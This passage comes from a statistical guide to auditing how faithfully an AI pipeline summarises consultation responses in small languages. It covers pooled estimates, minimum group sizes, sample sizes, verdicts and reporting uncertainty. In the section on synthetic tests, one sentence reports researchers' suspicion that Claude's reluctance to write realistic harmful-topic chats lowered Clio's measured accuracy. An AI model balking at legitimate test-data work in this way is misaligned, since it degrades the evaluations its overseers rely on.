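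Before anyone audits a record, the uniform prior implies an 85% chance that the pipeline misrepresents more than 15% of the speakers of S, and an average error rate of 50%, so it isn't neutral. Someone who believed this would not have used the pipeline. The all-language prior is a strong assumption in the other direction, since it implies that only about one language in 60 has a true rate above 15%. If S is known to have far less training text than most of the languages behind that figure, the tier prior is easier to defend than either. But its mean and its weight of 20 participants also need evidence, and an auditor who has none should show the result under several priors.

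### When a missed failure costs more

The posterior mean is the best single estimate if the harm from an estimation error is proportional to its square, so that overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally bad. But an authority may care much more about missing a failure than about paying for unnecessary translation.

This is a reason to change the threshold for action, not the model. If a missed failure is c times as bad as a false alarm, the authority should act whenever the probability of failure is above 1 ÷ (1 + c). Under the all-language prior, acting on S makes sense only if a missed failure is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, but under the tier prior it makes sense unless a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed failure. An auditor who reports the probability of failure, rather than only a single estimate of 9.7%, lets the authority apply its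 own judgment of how bad each error is.

*Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) used simulated hospital ratings to compare hierarchical models, which pool data across hospitals, with nonhierarchical models, which do not. Both were highly accurate at identifying very poor hospitals with very many cases. At low volumes, the hierarchical models missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals and the nonhierarchical models missed 65.3%, according to the trade magazine OR Manager (2016). But 38.9% of the hospitals that the nonhierarchical models labelled low-quality were average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical models.

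If both sets of figures apply to the same mix of hospitals, then for every 100 low-quality hospitals, the nonhierarchical models would correctly flag about 25 more hospitals than the hierarchical models and wrongly flag about 22 more. Glance and colleagues suggest that hierarchical models may be the better choice for setting payments if a false flag is worse than a missed failure. In an audit where a flag only leads someone to listen to more recordings, a missed failure seems worse than a false flag.

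### What a model can reveal

The case for pooling is strongest when the prior is roughly right. If true rates follow the all-language prior, the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 9% probability happen about 9% of the time. Of every 100 languages with three errors among 12 people, only nine would have a true rate above 15%. An auditor who used the uniform prior would expect 88 and would send translators to dozens of languages that did not need them. The direct estimate of 25% does not include a probability that the true rate is above 15%, and people who see it tend to supply their own.

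Pooling also leaves evidence of a problem in S. Even under the all-language prior, the probability that S exceeds the authority's tolerance of 5% rises from 55% before the audit to 92% after it. Under the other two priors, it is above 99% after the audit. Estimates of how badly the pipeline performs in S vary with the prior, but the results under all three support investigating it. Like the funnel plot, the model ranks language B as worse than S, with an estimate of 12.0% for B, although B's direct estimate is ten points lower than S's.

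A model can also reveal patterns that no single language could show. In the hospital data, George and colleagues estimated that a hospital's effect on the log-odds of death fell by 0.106 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of its volume (95% credible interval 0.096 to 0.116). A similar term for script or resource tier might show that the pipeline does worse in a group of languages, each with too few participants to provide convincing evidence on its own.

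Goodness-of-fit tests help explain such patterns. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether adding predictors to a model improved its fit by more than chance would. On the diabetes records described earlier, adding race, age and sex improved the fit for three of six performance measures, including accuracy, even when the model already included clinical information such as earlier hospital visits. Those clinical differences therefore did not fully explain the gaps between groups. In the consultation, an auditor could first include whether people typed or spoke, then add resource tier. If the tier still improved the fit, recording problems would not fully explain the gaps.

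All these benefits depend on what the auditor includes in the model. The official model of Medicare data did not show the effect of hospital volume, even though the effect was present in the data.

### Safeguards against a misleading model

The simplest safeguard is to print the direct estimate and the counts beside the pooled estimate. A reader who sees "3 of 12" next to 9.7% knows that the model has changed the estimate substantially and can ask why. This helps keep pooling from hiding the direct result, but it doesn't help the reader decide which estimate to believe.

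Adding a predictor for training text lets the data correct a bad shrinkage target. The expanded hospital models included the original as a special case, so their fits could have reduced to it if volume had not mattered. Instead, the simplest expansion made the held-out outcomes about 900 billion times as probable as the original model did. Another version also let the spread between hospitals change with volume, and its estimates showed that small hospitals differed more from one another than large ones did. This supports giving the small languages their own prior strength, as suggested earlier.

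Another safeguard is a prior that allows for exceptions. George and colleagues mention the Cauchy and t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution, and flexible models that sort hospitals into clusters. For languages, a mixture of two beta distributions is easy to explain. Suppose 90% of languages are ordinary and follow the all-language prior, while 10% are failing, with a mean rate of 25% and a prior worth only eight participants. The audit then helps to determine which group a language belongs to:

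| Errors among 12 people | Direct estimate | All-language prior | Mixture prior | Probability that the language is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 9.7% | 14.7% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 14.5% | 39% | 96% |
| 12 | 100% | 24.2% | 70% | over 99% |

The mixture still treats most small differences as chance, but it no longer shrinks a language's estimate strongly when its results are extreme. That solves the problem for a language with six errors, but the result for S still depends on the assumed share of failing languages. The probability that S's true error rate exceeds 15% is 15% if one language in fifty is failing, 34% if one in ten is, and 59% if three in ten are. Twenty small languages with 14 errors between them provide little basis for choosing among these shares.

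In a posterior predictive check, the auditor simulates many audits from the fitted model and compares them with the real one to see whether the model could plausibly have produced the results. Miller and colleagues combine such checks with tests on held-out data, where they compare the model with a simple baseline fitted separately to each group.

The all-language prior implies a 62% chance that at least one of the twenty small languages will have three or more errors, so S gives no reason to reject the prior. The chance that at least one will have five or more is only about 4%, so that result would cast doubt on the model. But even a language with a true error rate of 25% would rarely have that many errors.

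Totals make a better test, as they did for the hospitals. The all-language prior predicts 14.4 errors among the 240 participants in small languages, and the auditors found 14. The tier prior predicts 36, with a standard deviation of about seven, so it would fit badly if all twenty languages were in S's tier. But some may be languages like Norwegian, which are not. If only four were in S's tier, with five errors among 48 people, both priors would be compatible with the result. An auditor can make the test more demanding by leaving out each language in turn, or a whole tier, when fitting the model. Results from a later consultation would be an even better test, because they could not have influenced the choice of model.

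Finally, the auditor can change the shrinkage target and count how many conclusions change. Slides presented at FCSM (2013), a conference of the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, describe such a comparison for rates of a surgical complication. It shrinks the rates of teaching and non-teaching hospitals towards their own group averages instead of the overall average, then counts how many hospitals move from one side of the national average to the other. An auditor could count the languages that cross the authority's 15% threshold when the prior is based on the languages in the tier instead of all languages. A language that crosses it, as S does, needs more evidence before anyone relies on either estimate.

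### Failures that 12 participants cannot show

No safeguard can reliably find a failure confined to one language if that language's predictors don't indicate a problem. With a true error rate of 15%, an audit of 12 people finds at most one error 44% of the time. Even at 25%, it does so 16% of the time. A language that the pipeline handles well could give the same results, so neither a mixture prior nor a predictive check can detect the failure. T could be failing undetected. The audit of S did find errors, but the same checks can't tell whether S is failing or is an ordinary language whose audit found extra errors by chance.

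Failures that affect a small part of a language community are even harder to find. If 5% of the speakers of S use a rural dialect and the pipeline misrepresents them whenever they take part, a random sample of 12 speakers still has a 54% chance of including none of them. The audit might then find no errors.

A model also can't recover errors that are missing from the data, whether because a reader overlooked them or the people affected abandoned the form. The direct and pooled estimates will then both be too low. Predictive checks won't reveal this, because they compare the model only with the recorded errors.

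## Withholding small results or gathering more evidence

Twelve participants are too few to show whether the pipeline fails in S, so the authority has to decide whether to publish a figure for S. Many organisations set a minimum count in advance and publish no result for any group with fewer people. With a minimum of 10, the authority would publish results for S and T, but a minimum of 30 would exclude all twenty small languages.

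Minimum-count rules keep unreliable numbers out of reports and protect people whom readers could identify. These two purposes can require different minimums. An error rate from 12 people is a poor basis for a decision about translators, but publishing it may reveal nothing about any of the 12. If all 50 speakers of another language opposed online booking, publishing that result would reveal each person's opinion, even though 50 is a fairly large group.

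### Minimum group sizes in American schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US federal law of 2015, requires states to report school results for groups such as students with disabilities and students learning English, and to intervene where a group consistently does badly. Each state sets its own minimum group size. All4Ed's *N-Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018), a chart from an advocacy organisation, lists minimums of 10 to 30 students for interventions and 5 to 25 for public reports. New York, for example, published results for groups of five or more but held schools accountable only for groups of 30 or more. The Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* accepts a higher minimum for accountability than for reporting, because decisions with serious consequences need more precise data.

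Even the highest of these minimums leaves a lot of uncertainty. In an example from the Center for Assessment, a school where 60% of 30 students are proficient has an uncertainty range of about 42% to 78%. In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for every group, starting with groups of 10, a cutoff that some studies of bias use. In 90% of the simulations, the false positive rate for a group of 10 was between 11.5 percentage points lower and 18.8 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else. Garver and Hodge (2025), in *Complicating "Statistical Soundness"*, call the states' choices subjective, and the variety of minimums supports this.

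Higher minimum group sizes exclude many students from reported results. In *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light*, published by Education Next, Nora Gordon of Georgetown University used enrolment data from 26,710 elementary schools to calculate the share of Black third-graders whose group would be too small to count. Gordon also tested three ways of combining data.

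| Minimum | No combining | Combining grades 3 to 5 | Combining two years | Combining underserved groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 38.9% | 12.4% | 18.2% | 16.0% |

Combining data helps the smallest groups less. If schools reported results only for groups of at least 30 students, they would leave out 76.1% of American Indian and Alaska Native third-graders. Combining grades would lower that figure to 55.5%. Merging these students with other underserved groups would lower it to 37.0%, but many of the students added this way would have no separate result for their own group. Grouping languages by resource tier has the same drawback.

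States' own changes to the minimum also had large effects. When Hawaii lowered its minimum from 40 students to 20, the number of schools that left out students with disabilities fell from 126 to 44, according to All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018). Education Week (2005) reported that, in a study of test data from five states under an earlier law, almost every school could meet its targets without counting special education students as a separate group as the minimum approached 60 students.

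### The case for withholding and what it removes

If the authority prints "25%" beside S, some readers will quote it without the interval, and the supplier may lose a contract over three errors. Withholding the figure prevents this. A minimum fixed in advance also stops the authority from publishing flattering results for small languages while leaving out embarrassing ones.

The main objection is that the rule removes the groups most at risk, because languages with few participants often have little training text as well. A minimum of 30 would remove only 4% of the authority's participants but two thirds of its languages, and readers might assume that the pipeline works in the missing ones.

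Withholding small results can also create a false pattern. Two states asked why so many of the schools they had marked for extra support were middle schools where students with disabilities were struggling. Forrow and Kelly (2020), in *Why school accountability systems disproportionately identify middle schools' SWD subgroups for TSI*, found that these students had low test results at every school level, but middle schools were more likely to have enough of them taking the tests to meet the minimum. With a minimum of 30, the authority could make the same mistake and conclude that fidelity errors are mainly a problem in mid-sized languages like M.

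Organisations sometimes use evidence about privacy to justify a minimum group size meant to make results reliable, or the reverse. All4Ed argues for a minimum of 10 or fewer, citing NCES's *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010) as evidence that a minimum this low protects privacy and gives reliable results. Gordon replies that the NCES document concerns privacy in public reports, whereas the argument over minimums between 10 and 30 is about reliability. An auditor who copies a minimum of 10 from another organisation should find out which purpose it served there.

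Partial pooling is an alternative to setting a high minimum group size, though it can still mislead about an unusual group. Mathematica's *The Next Frontier in School Accountability Measures* reports that pooled results for groups of 10 to 19 students varied less than unpooled results for groups of 20 to 29.

A simpler compromise is to report that a language was present but not assessed, for example "Language S: 12 participants, too few to assess the error rate". Readers then can't mistake the missing figure for a good result, and speakers of S have grounds to ask for more evidence. The entry should give the reason for the missing rate, since the auditors may not have checked the records, may have checked too few, or may have withheld the result for privacy. If privacy is not a concern, it seems better to add the count of 3 in 12, because those three people were misrepresented whatever the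 error rate among speakers of S generally.

### Protecting people in small groups

An error count usually reveals less than the contributions themselves. "The report misrepresented 3 of 12 speakers of S" identifies nobody, but an example that mentions a mother without a smartphone who can't see her doctor might identify her to her neighbours. Opinions need more protection than error counts, especially when a whole group agrees. According to the Center for Assessment, some states publish broad categories, such as "greater than 90%", to avoid revealing that all or none of a group achieved a result.

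Withholding one language's result may not be enough if readers can work it out from the other figures. Suppose the authority reports a total of 14 errors across the twenty small languages and gives the results for every language except S. If those 19 results add up to 11 errors, readers can subtract to find that S had three. To prevent this, the authority would also have to withhold either a second language's result or the total.

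In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic applies a minimum-count rule to text. Clio uses Claude to summarise people's conversations with Claude, groups similar summaries into clusters and describes each cluster. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum matters because one person can have dozens of similar conversations. For the same reason, a consultation's minimum should count people rather than statements.

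Clio also prompts its models to leave out private details, and a model removes cluster descriptions that still contain them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to such rich text, so they rely on tests like this one.

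In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and concluded that layered safeguards like these, including minimum cluster sizes, do not adequately protect individuals. An outside audit that Anthropic reported in August 2026 did not reidentify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an adversary.

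A minimum cluster size can also cause fidelity errors. If only the 12 speakers of S object that their parents have no smartphones, a minimum of 20 people will remove the objection from the summary. Clio forms clusters by content, so the objection would stay in the summary if enough speakers of other languages shared it. An authority that uses such a rule should have someone read what the rule removes.

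For counts, the authority could use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. A common version adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε to each count. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people, which is equivalent to 0.35 percentage points of the error rate in A but 12 points in S, where the small sample already causes only slightly more uncertainty than that.

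### How many participants are enough

The equation behind the rule of three also gives the number of participants needed to show, with 95% confidence and no errors found, that the true error rate is below p:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate below 10%, this gives 28.4, so the auditors need 29 participants, compared with 59 for a rate below 5%. Both sample sizes work only if the auditors find no errors. Even a good pipeline makes some, so auditors may prefer a larger sample that allows for one or two.

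| Errors allowed | Participants needed to show a rate below 10% | Participants needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance of passing the 5% test if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 55% |

The auditors must choose a row before they start. If they check 59 people and extend the sample to 93 whenever they find one error, a language with a true error rate of 5% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%.

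The figures in the table also depend on the reader making no mistakes. A reader with a specificity of 0.95 has only a 5% chance of flagging none of 59 correct records, so a second person should check every flagged record. Estimating a rate precisely takes more participants than showing that it is low. If the true rate in S is about 25%, an interval of ±10 points requires about 72 participants, and an interval of ±5 points requires about 288.

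### Oversampling small languages

Suppose auditors have time to check 600 of the 6,000 contributions. A simple random sample would include one speaker of S on average, and 28% of the time it would include none. The auditors could oversample the small languages by checking all 240 contributions in them and a random 360 of the 5,760 in the larger languages.

The overall error rate then needs reweighting, because small languages make up 40% of the audit but only 4% of the consultation. If readers found 60 errors among the 240 (25%) and 18 among the 360 (5%), the raw rate would be 78 out of 600, or 13%. The correct estimate for the consultation is:

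0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 5% = 5.8%

Oversampling raises the standard error of this overall estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points, a small loss of precision that is worth accepting for a complete check of twenty languages.

The authority can also oversample speakers of small languages when it recruits participants. *Addressing significant inequity*, an article in the New Zealand Medical Journal, describes the principle of "equal explanatory power", which gives the statistical needs of Māori the same status as those of the total population. Health surveys achieve it by recruiting equal numbers of Māori and non-Māori participants, though the article says this will not always be possible. To reach 59 participants in each small language, the authority would need to find 47 more speakers of each, or 940 people in total. Choi and colleagues warn that collecting more data about marginalised groups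 can reduce their privacy, so the authority should have a clear use for the extra contributions before it asks for them.

### Confirming a flag on new data

A two-stage audit needs fewer new participants because the auditors use the first results to choose languages and collect new data only in those. The new data are essential. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on drug trials, describes drawing conclusions about a subgroup from the same data used to find it as a fundamental challenge. In *How Not to Fool Ourselves about Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, a review with examples from education research, von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) conclude that many reported differences between groups turned out to be false, exaggerated or impossible to replicate.

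In the earlier example, four of the 20 small languages have a true error rate of 25% and the other 16 have a rate of 5%. In the first stage, the auditors flag every language with at least two errors among its 12 participants. On average, they flag 3.4 of the four failing languages and 1.9 of the others. In the second stage, they recruit 36 new speakers of each flagged language and confirm a failure only if they find at least six errors among the new speakers.

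A failing language that reaches the second stage has a 92% chance of confirmation, and any other language has less than a 1% chance. Over both stages, the auditors would confirm 77% of the failing languages and need about 190 new participants on average. A single-stage audit with a Bonferroni correction would need 460 more participants for similar power, because it would have to bring all twenty languages up to 35 people each.

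The auditors should estimate the rate from the second stage alone. If they found three errors among the 36 new speakers of S, the estimate would be 8.3%. Including the first stage, with three errors among 12 speakers, would raise it to 12.5%, but S reached the second stage because of those first three errors. The lack of a flag does not mean that a language has passed, since the first stage will miss some failing languages.

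### Test contributions with known content

If the authority has already checked all 12 speakers of S and can't recruit more, it can create test contributions. Someone writes a list of facts, such as "supports online booking" and "her mother has no smartphone and can't see the doctor". A speaker of S records a message that conveys them, the auditors run the recording through the pipeline, and a reviewer checks whether the output contains the same facts.

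Since the auditors know what the message means, the reviewer doesn't need to read S. The auditors can use the same facts in every language, so differences in subject matter do not affect the comparison. They can also target suspected weaknesses, for example by including short negations and dropped subjects.

However, recordings from the same speaker are clustered, just as statements are. With the earlier intraclass correlation of 0.3, 20 messages from each of three people provide only about as much information as one message from each of nine people. Asking 20 people for three messages each would be better.

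### Clio's test in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats. They chose 20 general topics and had a version of Claude generate narrower subjects and user messages, varying the length, tone and language at random. Claude then continued each conversation. Clio summarised the chats, grouped them into clusters and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

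| Language | Chats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,354 | 95.4% |
| Ukrainian | 1,243 | 95.2% |
| Spanish | 1,283 | 95.0% |
| Japanese | 1,297 | 94.4% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,296 | 94.2% |
| French | 1,260 | 94.2% |
| Russian | 1,261 | 94.1% |
| Hindi | 1,330 | 94.1% |
| Portuguese | 1,343 | 94.1% |
| Catalan | 1,299 | 94.1% |
| Armenian | 1,302 | 93.9% |
| Arabic | 1,294 | 93.9% |
| Afrikaans | 1,295 | 93.7% |
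| Turkish | 1,357 | 93.5% |
| Georgian | 1,262 | 92.7% |

With about 1,300 chats per language, chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points, and the observed figure is 0.67. The results therefore give no good evidence that Clio handles Georgian worse than English on this task. They also rule out large differences among the 15 languages, at least for chats like these, whereas an audit of a dozen people would be too small to do so.

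But choosing the right topic is much easier than representing a person's view. A summary that turned "my mother has no smartphone" into "my mother has a smartphone" would still belong under the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues also had people check 200 summaries of real conversations, half chosen at random and half from conversations flagged by safety software. The reviewers judged 93% of the random half and 98% of the flagged half accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. This check is closer to an audit of fidelity errors, but Tamkin and colleagues did not break down the results by language.

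### What synthetic tests miss

Claude wrote the test chats, and Claude models then interpreted them. If a model can use only a standard, simple form of a language, it will write test messages in that form and probably interpret them correctly. Real speakers may use a dialect, mix languages or make spelling mistakes, so the test could overstate accuracy on real chats. Unrealistic synthetic text can also lower measured accuracy. Clio's accuracy was 84% on a second set of chats about harmful subjects, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect that part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples.

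Translated test messages have a similar weakness. A translator working from English may include many subject pronouns that a speaker of S would leave out. The pipeline would then pass the test and still attribute the woman's complaint about the doctor to the wrong person. Written tests also skip transcription, where hesitations, accents and background noise can cause errors.

The auditors can make the test more realistic by describing a situation to speakers of S and letting them respond in their own words, on their own phones. They can also check how realistic the test is in a larger language, A, where readers found errors for 5% of the real participants. If the pipeline makes errors on only 1% of test contributions in A, the test is too easy, and a good result on the same test in S would be weak evidence that the pipeline works there.

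## Telling commissioners what is and is not known

The auditors found no errors among the 12 speakers of T, and a hurried authority may take that as proof that the pipeline works in T. This is the most harmful way to misread a per-language report, because nobody rechecks a language that looks fine. If the true error rate were 15% in all twenty small languages, and each had 12 speakers, about three of the languages would still show no errors (0.85¹² is about 14%).

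### Four verdicts

Auditors can prevent this misreading by giving each language a verdict according to a fixed rule. The rule needs a tolerance, which the commissioner sets before the audit. Earlier examples used 5%, but suppose here that the authority will accept an error rate of up to 10%. The auditors compare this figure with the 95% Wilson interval for each language:

- Shown acceptable: the whole interval is below 10%.
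- Shown failing: the whole interval is above 10%.
- Undecided: the interval includes 10%.
- Not assessed: nobody has compared the pipeline's output with the original contributions.

Language A, with an interval of 3.3% to 7.6%, is shown acceptable. It also meets the stricter standard suggested earlier for certificates. If its true rate were 10%, the auditors would find 20 or fewer errors among 400 people only 0.02% of the time, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.17%. M (4.1% to 15.0%), S (8.9% to 53.2%) and T (0% to 24.2%) are undecided and need more evidence, even though T had no observed errors and S had an observed rate of 25%. None of the four is shown failing, which would take a result such as 20 errors among 100 people (13.3% to 28.9%). If the authority could find no reader for a fifth language, U, that language would be not assessed, and it would need a reader before the auditors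 could gather any evidence.

An audit cannot show that a language with 12 participants is acceptable at this tolerance, because it takes 35 error-free records to bring the upper limit below 10%. (The earlier figure of 29 came from a one-sided test, which is less strict.) The audit can show that such a language is failing, but only if it finds four or more errors, and a language with a true error rate of 25% would have that many just 35% of the time. The auditors know this before they read any records, so they should tell the commissioner before it pays for the audit.

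If the authority chose the tolerance after seeing the results, it could also choose the verdicts. The results would show that S fails at a tolerance of 8%, and that M and T are acceptable at 25%.

### Why a tolerance is better than a comparison with English

Many evaluations instead test whether a language differs significantly from English or another well-served language, and treat "no significant difference" as a pass. If the authority used A as its benchmark, T and M would pass. S would fail (p = 0.024, Fisher's exact test) unless the auditors corrected for the number of languages.

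This test is flawed because a language is more likely to pass when it has fewer participants. If the pipeline's true error rate in a language were 25%, the language would pass 39% of the time with 12 participants, 74% with four and 94% with two. The tolerance rule correctly makes an undecided verdict more likely when there are fewer participants.

The comparison also depends on the error rate for English speakers, which is the benchmark. If the pipeline misrepresented 20% of them, it could do the same to speakers of every other language and pass. With large samples, it could fail even though its error rates are well within the tolerance. For example, the difference between 3% in English and 5% in Portuguese would be statistically significant with 1,000 participants in each language.

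The comparison does help in judging equal treatment, which the tolerance does not measure. Error rates of 1% and 9% are both acceptable under the rule, but speakers of the language with the 9% rate might reasonably object. The auditors can report the difference with an interval alongside the verdicts. For M and A, the observed difference is 3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 1.7 points in M's favour to 10.2 points in A's. Medical statisticians handle a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

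### A model table

The table below gives the commissioner the information it needs to act on each language. It assumes that A has 2,000 participants, M has 600, and S and T both have little training text.

| | A | M | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,000 | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| Number audited | 400, at random | 100, at random | All 12 | All 12 |
| People misrepresented | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
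| Direct estimate (95% interval) | 5% (3.3% to 7.6%) | 8% (4.1% to 15.0%) | 25% (8.9% to 53.2%) | 0% (0% to 24.2%) |
| Pooled estimate, if the language resembles all the others | 5.1% (3.3% to 7.3%) | 7.3% (3.7% to 12.0%) | 9.7% (3.7% to 18.1%) | 4.8% (1.0% to 11.3%) |
| Pooled estimate, if it resembles languages with little training text | Does not apply | Does not apply | 18.8% (7.5% to 33.7%) | 9.4% (2.0% to 21.4%) |
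| Reference reading | Two readers, a third for disagreements | Two readers | One reader, unfamiliar with some dialects | One reader |
| Verdict at 10% | Shown acceptable | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Next step | Correct the 20 records; audit again if the pipeline changes | Read the other 500 contributions | Correct the three records; have people read all future contributions | Have people read all future contributions |

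The first two rows show whether the auditors read everything or only a sample. Errors appear as a count, such as "3 of 12" instead of "25%", so that readers can see how small the sample is.

The two rows of pooled estimates show how much the result depends on the model. The verdict uses the direct interval. If it used the first pooled interval, T would narrowly miss the tolerance, and a prior worth 150 participants instead of 50 would be enough to show T acceptable. The authority would then certify T almost entirely on evidence from speakers of other languages.

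The row on reference readings is needed because an interval does not reflect the quality of the evidence behind it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* calls uncertainty about the figure itself direct and uncertainty about the quality of the evidence indirect. The verdict for A depends on the reading being reasonably good. If none of the 20 flags were false alarms, the readers would need to catch at least 76% of errors to keep the upper limit at or below 10%.

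People reading the report may react strongly to this row. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people trusted and used information less when a label described the evidence as low-quality. A label of "uncertain quality" had much the same effect, and giving a reason for the label did not change this. "One reader" may therefore make the result for T look poor, although that reader could be excellent. It is still better to include the row, because the commissioner can pay for a second reader.

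A language that nobody assessed should still have its own column, with its cells left empty. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests that showing such gaps in tables of drug information could make a source more credible.

### What to write about S and T

Many people will read only the sentence that accompanies the table. For S, it could be:

"The pipeline misrepresented three of the 12 people who answered in S. The results are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9% to 53% among speakers of S, so we do not know whether the pipeline meets the 10% limit."

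For T:

"We found no errors for the 12 people who answered in T, but the results are consistent with an error rate of up to 24% among speakers of T, so they do not show that the pipeline works in T."

Both keep the participants separate from speakers in general, and "consistent with" avoids stating a probability that a confidence interval does not provide.

### Whether ranges reduce trust

Auditors may want to leave the ranges out for fear of looking unsure of their results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether this fear is justified. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000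 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement reduced trust significantly. When the researchers combined four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, while the verbal statement lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21.

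The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website and had 1,531 participants. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians who produced it.

The exact wording also mattered. The third experiment tested formats based on those of the UK's Office for National Statistics. Trust held up when people read that unemployment had fallen by "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", but fell by about a third of a standard deviation when the same range appeared as "±99,000" or without the central estimate. A later experiment on migration figures found no significant harm from "±", so the evidence against it is mixed. But "±" would still be wrong for S, because S's interval extends much further above 25% than below. Adding only the word "estimated"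 did not make people see the number as less certain, so it can't replace a range.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source.

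Ranges might reduce trust very little partly because people give them little attention. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range of 439 to 698 around an estimate of 555 daily deaths considered the number no more uncertain than people who saw no range. A commissioner might give as little attention to the 44-point range for S as to the 4-point range for A. This risk is the main reason to print a verdict as well as a range.

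Wider reviews also find that communicating uncertainty has little effect on trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and no detectable effect in 23 of the individual studies. Most of the studies used fictitious situations without a real communicator. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, also found that uncertainty about numbers did not affect credibility, though it made people's attitudes slightly more negative.

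Some evidence is less reassuring. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review by the Canadian government researchers Gretton and Mastroianni, notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. In one study it describes, giving a range for the risk of a drug's side effects made the messenger seem less credible. Most of this research measured the general public's reactions, and a commissioner deciding whether to hire a translator may react differently.

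### When an interval makes a difference look too large

Even readers who notice an interval can misunderstand what it describes. A confidence interval shows how precisely the auditors know an average, but gives little information about how much individual outcomes vary. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested the consequences of this misunderstanding with an imaginary game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice. Participants could rent a special boulder that travelled slightly further on average and would win 57% of the time.

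The first experiment had 2,351 participants. Some saw a graph with 95% confidence intervals for the average distances, and others saw 95% prediction intervals, which contain about 95% of individual slides. Those who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. The confidence interval group would also pay 80 units of the game's currency for it, and the prediction interval group 50, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. Someone who maximised expected winnings would have paid 17.5. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the payment gap but did not eliminate it.

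In the second experiment, the researchers kept the confidence intervals but stretched the vertical axis to cover the range of individual slides. For the small effect, this lowered the average payment from 88 units to 70. Prediction intervals lowered it to 52, and an animation of individual slides lowered it to 49. Zhang, Heck and colleagues later found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

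A report with large samples could cause the same mistake. If 5,000 people in each language gave error rates of 5% in A and 8% in M, the two intervals would be short and far apart, and readers might think the pipeline performs terribly in M. But if the auditors drew one speaker of each language at random, the pipeline would represent both correctly or misrepresent both 88% of the time, usually the former. It would misrepresent only the speaker of M 7.6% of the time, and only the speaker of A 4.6% of the time. Prediction intervals make little sense for yes-or-no outcomes, but "8 in 100 compared with 5 in 100" serves a similar purpose. The axis of any graph should also start at zero and extend well beyond the highest rate.

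### False certainty and the excuse for inaction

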